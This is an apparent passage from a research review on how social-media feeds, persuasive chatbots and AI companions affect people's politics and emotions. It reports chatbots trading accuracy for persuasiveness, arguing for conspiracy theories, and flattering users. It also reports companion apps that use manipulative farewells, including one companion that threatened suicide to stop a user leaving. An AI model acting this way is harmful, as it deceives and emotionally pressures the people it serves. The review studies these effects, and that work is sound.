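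The fall in polarisation is somewhat uncertain for two reasons. Only 3,739 participants completed the final survey, although the drop-out rate was similar in every group. The researchers also planned to test ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect in that direction with a different method.

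This fall is no larger than some estimates that Nyhan and colleagues reported as showing no effect. The two studies' headline claims, that feeds can reduce polarisation and that they do not polarise, may therefore exaggerate how much the results differ. But Nyhan and colleagues say they could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD, so some of the difference may be real. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the difference to the choice of posts. Meta's experiment made room for more content from the other side, whatever its tone, whereas several of the new rankings looked for posts that both sides might appreciate.

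### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

YouTube has a reputation for drawing people towards extreme views by recommending one video after another. People worry about both "filter bubbles", where the recommendations keep matching what someone has just watched, and "rabbit holes", where they also become more extreme.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for others the recommendations were evenly split between the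 two sides.

The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their opinions hardly changed. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

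However, the test was weaker than it sounds. Participants made at most four choices, and the slanted system shifted those choices by 6 to 12 percentage points, or less than half a video per person. The opening video made more difference to moderates, whose views depended on whether the researchers had given them a liberal or a conservative one. So the videos could persuade people, but a modest change in the recommendations did not change what they watched enough to have much effect.

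The fourth experiment tested the effect of a rabbit hole by assigning people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally partisan or became more extreme. This did not substantially change opinions either. Liu and colleagues also doubt that rabbit holes are common, because the real recommendations they collected became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. They acknowledge that YouTube changed its system in 2019 and may have been worse before that.

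Studies of YouTube have had mixed results. One team ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that the site steered right-wing users towards extreme videos, though the increase at each step was small. Another found that YouTube soon stopped recommending extreme content to accounts that switched to moderate videos. People who watch extremist channels tend to subscribe to them already, which suggests that they seek the channels out but doesn't show how they first found them. If YouTube recommended the channels to them, its effect would resemble that of X, where brief exposure to the algorithm has a lasting influence because people choose to follow accounts it showed them.

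### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they miss anything that would happen only if a whole platform changed. One such effect is on friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a calmer feed makes each user 2 degrees warmer towards the other party. Suppose also that for every degree by which a person's friends warm up, that person warms by another half a degree, because the friends post fewer insults. If the platform gives everyone the new feed, the total effect is:

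2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 degrees

An experiment on a few thousand people scattered across the country would detect only the first 2 degrees, because nearly all their friends would still have the old feed. Iyer notes that Meta's test of the chronological feed had the same limitation. Participants still saw posts from friends with ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence them indirectly.

Researchers can simulate a change to a whole platform, but only by making assumptions about how people behave. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled which posts people see and which of those they share. They fitted the model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, these users spread their attention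 over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. Reminding users to think about accuracy, or warning them in advance about manipulation, did not have this effect on audiences.

This suggests that a chronological feed could change the shape of a public debate even if, as on Facebook, it doesn't detectably change any individual's attitudes. But the model covers what people retweet, not what they believe. It also assumes that people only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before, so the simulated feeds cannot introduce anyone to a new account. Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm has its lasting effect by introducing people to new accounts.

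Experiments on individuals also leave out how ranking changes what creators produce. A politician who gets attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand people's browsers hide the insults. If a whole platform stopped rewarding insults, the politician might change tone, and even people who never open the app could notice. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to make the effect of their rankings larger. Their experiment also altered feeds only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so it may have understated the effect. Both points are reasonable, but the larger effect remains a prediction. Creators might instead learn to write partisan posts that seem constructive, or take their insults to another platform. Members of the team are building software that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds of this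 kind. This will show whether people want such feeds, but it may not show whether the feeds reduce hostility, because the people who choose them may be less hostile to begin with.

The hardest effect to measure is the one ranked feeds had before a study began. By 2020 many Facebook users had spent a decade with ranked feeds, and three months without one may not undo the effects. Nyhan and colleagues compared people who had joined Facebook at different times and found no evidence that they responded differently. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the feed had already changed long-standing users' views, because even recent members had friends and favourite news sources that ranked feeds had influenced. Nyhan and colleagues suggest studying new users and running longer experiments. A platform could assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed on the day they open an account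 and survey them for several years, which would at least separate the feed's effect from that of any earlier use of the platform.

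## Can chatbots change minds better than people?

Conversation might change political views more than a new feed ranking does, as the two-step model of media influence suggests. In a typical test of chatbot persuasion, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a persuader for about ten minutes, and then rate it again. If they end up 5 points closer to the persuader's side than people who chatted about something unrelated, the effect is 5 points.

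For years chatbots and people seemed about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of 121 earlier experiments, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found an average difference between language models and people of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But they pooled few studies, and the choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between them. An average near zero can therefore include some chatbots that are less persuasive than people and others that are much more persuasive.

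### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Without this information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person. When GPT-4 had it, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. By a simpler calculation, GPT-4's lead was 0.36 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100.

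The human debaters had no financial reason to win, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid persuaders for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. They chose Claude's suggested answer 68% of the time and a human persuader's 60% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Honest advice from Claude raised this to 82% and misleading advice lowered it to 55%, compared with 78% and 62% for human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall but was better at persuading participants to choose wrong answers.

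In both experiments the human persuaders were ordinary members of online survey panels. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against much stronger competition. They first held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's views on British policy issues.

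| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further eight hours or so with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

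The AI models moved people by about 13 points. That was 8.2 points more than random members of the public did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Among people who had opposed the persuader's position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

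Coaching let the debaters reread their old conversations, see which had worked and find out what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the gain in persuasion, about 1 point, was too small to distinguish from chance. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment.

This is strong evidence that chatbots are better than skilled strangers at persuading people by text. It is weaker evidence about canvassers at their best, because people can normally see and hear them. The chat software also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared paragraphs or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written text but may have slowed them down. The comparison did not include friends, doctors or colleagues, who do much of the persuading in ordinary life.

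### What gives chatbots the advantage

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write messages about as long as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. On average, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

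This suggests that chatbots persuade better than people by supplying more material in the time available, and that they don't need special insight into the person they are talking to. People who talked to the restricted version rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on each measure. They also felt less understood, but that drop was about half as large. The result may also explain why GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly win its debates with members of the public in 2025, since Salvi and colleagues had told it to write only a sentence or two at each stage.

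An earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested other possible causes separately. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The table shows how much each change to the model or the format added to the persuasive effect, and the size of the effect without that change.

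| Change | Effect without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it had written | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it had written | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training for open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
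| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Tailoring to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training worked much like the tuning that makes chatbots pleasant. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of a far larger commercial model. Training models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

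Model size mattered less than these figures might suggest. Among commercial models, which developers tune in different ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power. An update made for some other reason can therefore change how persuasive a chatbot is.

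The gain from conversation is harder to interpret. The conversations averaged seven exchanges, so they probably contained more arguments than a 200-word message, which may explain some of the extra 3 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one, though smaller experiments could easily miss a gain of only about 3 points.

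The best-supported explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness is the number of factual claims they make. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between all the conditions tested. Telling the chatbot to use techniques that political campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The number of claims could still be a proxy for something else, such as an appearance of expertise. Liu and colleagues suspected that confident language explained Claude's persuasiveness in their quiz experiment, because Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally" than people did. In the contest with experts, however, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders but was still more persuasive.

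### Does it help to know the person?

Many people worry that a chatbot could use personal data to find each user's weak spot. The debate experiment was too small to settle whether such data makes GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 was clearly better than people only when it had information about its opponent, but the difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it is not statistically significant. The data may have raised the odds of persuasion by as much as 128% or lowered them by as much as 3%. Salvi and colleagues had miscalculated this comparison and published an *Author Correction* (2026) in September 2026.

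The larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of tailoring. The researchers put people's opinions and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained models on personalised conversations and used personal data to choose among draft replies. None added more than 1 point. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a more recent paper, also notes that large studies have found little benefit from tailoring over a good generic prompt.

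Some positive results come from comparisons more favorable to tailoring. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people were willing to donate more to politicians when an AI-written message matched their ideology than when it was written for the opposite ideology. The mismatched message may have put people off. A campaign would want to know whether a tailored message beats its best general one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should now ask which kinds of tailoring work. It describes a study in which tailoring helped when it guided how a chatbot presented statistics.

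The experiments also gave chatbots little more than a person's age, party and a paragraph of opinion. An assistant with a memory could learn far more in a year of conversations about someone's health, job and marriage. The small gains so far are good evidence that demographic targeting isn't powerful, but they are little evidence of what such an assistant could do.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. A fact-checking model whose ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive features would shift people's views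 by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, roughly twice the average share.

These chatbots do not seem to get their persuasiveness from false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts to include doubtful ones. Listeners rarely notice the false claims. In the later contest with experts, people were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false.

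Chatbots can also make more errors when they argue for one side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, described in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones, even though the chatbots were told to stick to facts.

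In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They used conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, nearly all of them false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants found the chatbot more informative and less adversarial when it supported the theory, possibly because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

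An instruction to use only accurate information made the chatbot better at lowering belief in conspiracies than at raising it. It lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them and raised it by 4.6 points when arguing for them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%. The 4.6-point rise shows that a chatbot can still mislead people with mostly true statements by choosing which ones to mention. In the experiments without this instruction, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started, but most people who pick up a false belief outside a laboratory will never get such a correction.

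### Votes, petitions and donations

Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A co-author told Science in Poland that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts are about four times the effect of traditional adverts in the previous two presidential elections. David Rand, another co-author, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about 10 points, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

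A referee pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that a drop from 100 to 98 in someone's support for a candidate makes no difference on election day. But the chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. Lin and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot supported that candidate rather than the rival, by 2 to 3 percentage points in the United States and 8 to 10 in Canada. These gaps combine both chatbots' effects, so each one's own effect was smaller. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when told to avoid them. The same restriction made no significant difference for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney.

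In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly by having chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It still raised signing by 16 points, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

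Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot can therefore get supporters to act without persuading anyone new. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behaviour, but their two analyses compared only 15 and eight versions of the chatbot. Even with 15 versions, they could easily have missed a correlation as large as 0.5.

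In the last part of the contest with experts, Claude competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Both tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more. Participants had only just received the pound, so this is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to set up a monthly payment from their own salary.

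### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after the same period. But in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the reduction persisted for two months. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls that effect relatively large but notes that the experiment did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader.

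The longest follow-up comes from the contest with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations about British policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer detectable. Claude's advantage over the canvassers in raising donations had also disappeared after four and a half months, when people received a new pound to divide.

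Repeated conversations might keep an effect alive. If each monthly conversation moved someone by 9 points and 40% of the total survived to the next month, the effect immediately after each conversation would be:

9, 12.6, 14.0, 14.6 … approaching 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points

The effect would drop to about 6 points before each new conversation. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject works as well as the first, which nobody has shown. It may also overstate how quickly people return to their old views. A steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% of the effect after five months, but the follow-up found about 14% after five to ten months. Some of the change seems to fade quickly and some seems to last, although the 1.9 points that remained could plausibly be as little as 0.4.

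### From a paid session to everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take a survey for money, whereas a voter at home can ignore a campaign's chatbot. People in the 2025 study could have left with their fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so talking politics with a chatbot is evidently not a chore once people start, but getting them to start is harder. If a campaign messaged 100,000 voters and 2% of them held a full conversation, a 13-point shift in those people would move the whole group's average by about a quarter of a point. Several months later, if 1.9 points of that shift remained, the group's average would be less than a twentieth of a point from where it started.

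Participants also heard from only one persuader. In an election, voters hear from both sides, and if both use equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. The size of the shift also depended on the subject. Among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was in double figures, several times that in the presidential race, where most people already had firm views.

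An assistant that someone uses every day could have more influence than a campaign's chatbot because the person already talks to it, it may remember their circumstances, and it has often been right about other things. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political text messages can be unusually effective when they come from friends. If people come to treat an assistant like a friend, it may gain some of the same advantage. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were willing to seek advice from a flattering chatbot, which gives this idea some indirect support.

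But familiarity can also make people more sceptical. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude began with a 13-point lead over human persuaders and lost about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where it argued for a wrong answer. Once participants had seen through one of these attempts, they followed its advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% before. They did not become similarly wary of human persuaders. People have a good chance of catching an error in a quiz because they sometimes know the answer, but they are much less likely to notice when an assistant gives a slanted account of a pension reform.

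Most assistants are not meant to win arguments, but they may still influence opinions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which chatbots influenced people's views by discussing two candidates' policies, though they had not been instructed to favour either. An assistant can also influence people's opinions through what it helps them write. In an experiment published by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards.

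These are one-off sessions too. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to assistants with different political leanings for several months and measured their opinions at the end. Each conversation could have a far smaller effect than in the persuasion experiments and still matter. An assistant that moved all its users by half a point would change the average about twice as much as the example campaign, which moved 2% of its voters by 13 points.

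## Do AI companions make people want more of them?

The more often people return to an AI companion, the more chances it has to influence them. Some return because it helps them or because they enjoy it. Others may return because they feel a need for it, even though they enjoy it less than they used to. People are emotionally dependent on a companion when they keep relying on it and would be distressed to lose it, whether or not they still enjoy it or find it helpful. Researchers have borrowed a distinction from the study of drug addiction to tell this dependence apart from ordinary fondness.

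### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure that something gives, and wanting is the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that separated them. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stopped seeking food and drink, but still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly without seeming to enjoy it more.

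Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes this system more reactive in vulnerable people, so that reminders of the drug trigger stronger wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades. In a ten-year study they cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time but did not like it more. Wanting something more without enjoying it more is a warning sign because people normally do less of something as they enjoy it less, and stop when it becomes dull.

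The theory is hard to apply to chatbots. Researchers put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire, and *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this "wanting" need not be conscious. In one experiment, cocaine users who were given two buttons kept choosing the one that delivered a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that both were worthless. A questionnaire would have missed this preference. Robinson and Berridge also write that distress at going without a drug is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. They now think that some people develop the same kind of "wanting" for gambling, food or sex, but they do not discuss chatbots.

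### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Hannah Rose Kirk, who had argued that companions can change what their users want, then led two trials that tested part of the idea. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults, matched to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

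Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot with one of five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results.

The chatbot was a version of Meta's Llama. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in one layer after another before it produces a word. Kirk and colleagues took thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. From these they worked out a list of numbers, the steering vector, that makes the first kind of reply more likely when software adds it to the activations and less likely when software subtracts it. During each conversation, the software made this change at one layer:

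new activations = original activations + (λ × steering vector)

The researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it was an ordinary Llama model, and at 1 it was at its most personal and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to "be warm" because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon such instructions. In tests, requests to change style moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

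The steering also changed how much the chatbot flattered people. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a steering setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of settings. Some of the effects below may therefore come from flattery, which Ibrahim and colleagues found can make people less satisfied with their friends.

### Liking faded and attachment grew

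The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. Points are out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (n.s.) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points |
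| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (n.s.) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (n.s.) |

The warm chatbot lost most of its lead in engagingness over the month, but slightly more than half of that change came from people liking the cold chatbot more. The warm chatbot's ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while the cold chatbot's rose by 0.19 points a session.

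Each Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This measure of separation distress rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer settings. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues contrast this pattern with a good friendship, where the excitement also fades but the attachment deepens as people benefit from the relationship. The decline in feeling understood may depend on the chatbot, because users of the affirming chatbot in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues felt better understood over time.

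The intention to seek companionship is the closest of these measures to wanting more. It was 5.8 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones (plausible range 3.2 to 8.5), though this difference may partly reflect cold chatbots putting people off the idea. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised the intention by a further 7.5 points.

People did not become noticeably healthier. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into two scores, and the results make it unlikely that warmth improved either score by more than about 0.1 SD. The results do not show how people would have felt after a month without any chatbot. Warmth added 2.5 points to the lift in mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional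 health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy.

The moderate setting, 0.5, produced the highest ratings, the most attachment and the greatest intention to seek companionship. All three were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become uneasy when a machine gushes about its feelings. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about 0.28, more than halfway from an ordinary Llama to 0.5.

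### One extra person in 23

An average can hide people who become dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed and in separation distress, their measure of wanting. Both trends rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of "dependency formation".

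They then calculated the "number needed to harm", a figure from epidemiology that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the others)

The reported figures imply that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one. The difference, 4.3 percentage points before rounding, is roughly one extra person for every 23 with a warm chatbot. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot (about 27%) and people who discussed policy with a cold one (about 18%), at one extra person for every 11.

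This does not mean that one user in 11 becomes dependent. Nearly a fifth of the people who spent a month discussing British policy with a cold chatbot also showed the "dependency" pattern, and they probably weren't hooked. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it counts people who grew even very slightly bored and very slightly sadder. The trend in wanting rests on one question that people answered four times. Most of the average rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending without being dependent on it.

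The question also measures something closer to withdrawal than to wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. Because the researchers paid people to turn up every weekday, the trial could not show whether a warm chatbot made them come back by choice. A better test would leave the chatbot available for several months after the payments stopped and count the visits. Still, the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the warmth probably caused more people to show the pattern. The evidence is fairly strong for warmth and personal topics together but borderline for warmth alone.

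At the end of each trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, in their own time, or leave. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice those in the single-session trial, which implies a rate there of about 28%. This comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other. Within the four-week trial, goodbye rates for warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

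The four-week group also intended more strongly to seek companionship than the single-session group. However, the four-week group answered just after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after their only one. This difference in timing also affects the finding that a month of political conversations was associated with better emotional health than a single session, while a month of personal conversations made no difference. Kirk and colleagues read this finding as a sign that personal conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

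A longer study suggests that many people can stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots at all. But 743 of the original 1,182 did not answer, and they may have been more or less likely to quit.

### When users say goodbye

Some apps also try to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They judged whether the replies were emotionally manipulative, using 200 from each app. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.AI's and 14% of Chai's, an average of 37% across these five apps. They found none in the replies of the sixth,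 Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
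| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in a description | 1.59 | 63 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint greatly increased the number of messages, but from a baseline near zero, and it kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, such as one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too."

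This resembles wanting without liking, since people did more of something they did not enjoy more. But staying a minute to find out what a chatbot will say is much less than dependence, and the experiment tested only one farewell per person. The tactics may even drive users away. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and to speak badly of it.

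A companion's pleas may have more effect on someone who has known it for months. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. When one student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When a third wanted to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself, and she is now afraid to try another one.

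Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, so such appeals do not always work. The sample is small and came partly from people who had posted about their relationships online. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the story more than from any plan to keep her from leaving. Companions can also let people go. In an example from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test that counts pressure to stay as a failure, a small Gemini model playing a barman hands over the bill without argument when a customer wants to pay and walk home.

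### Which companions go with signs of addiction?

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums. The researchers used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion, sort the companions into ten roles, and check for six signs from a standard model of behavioural addiction. The signs include using the chatbot to manage one's mood, letting it dominate daily thoughts, and letting it harm work or relationships.

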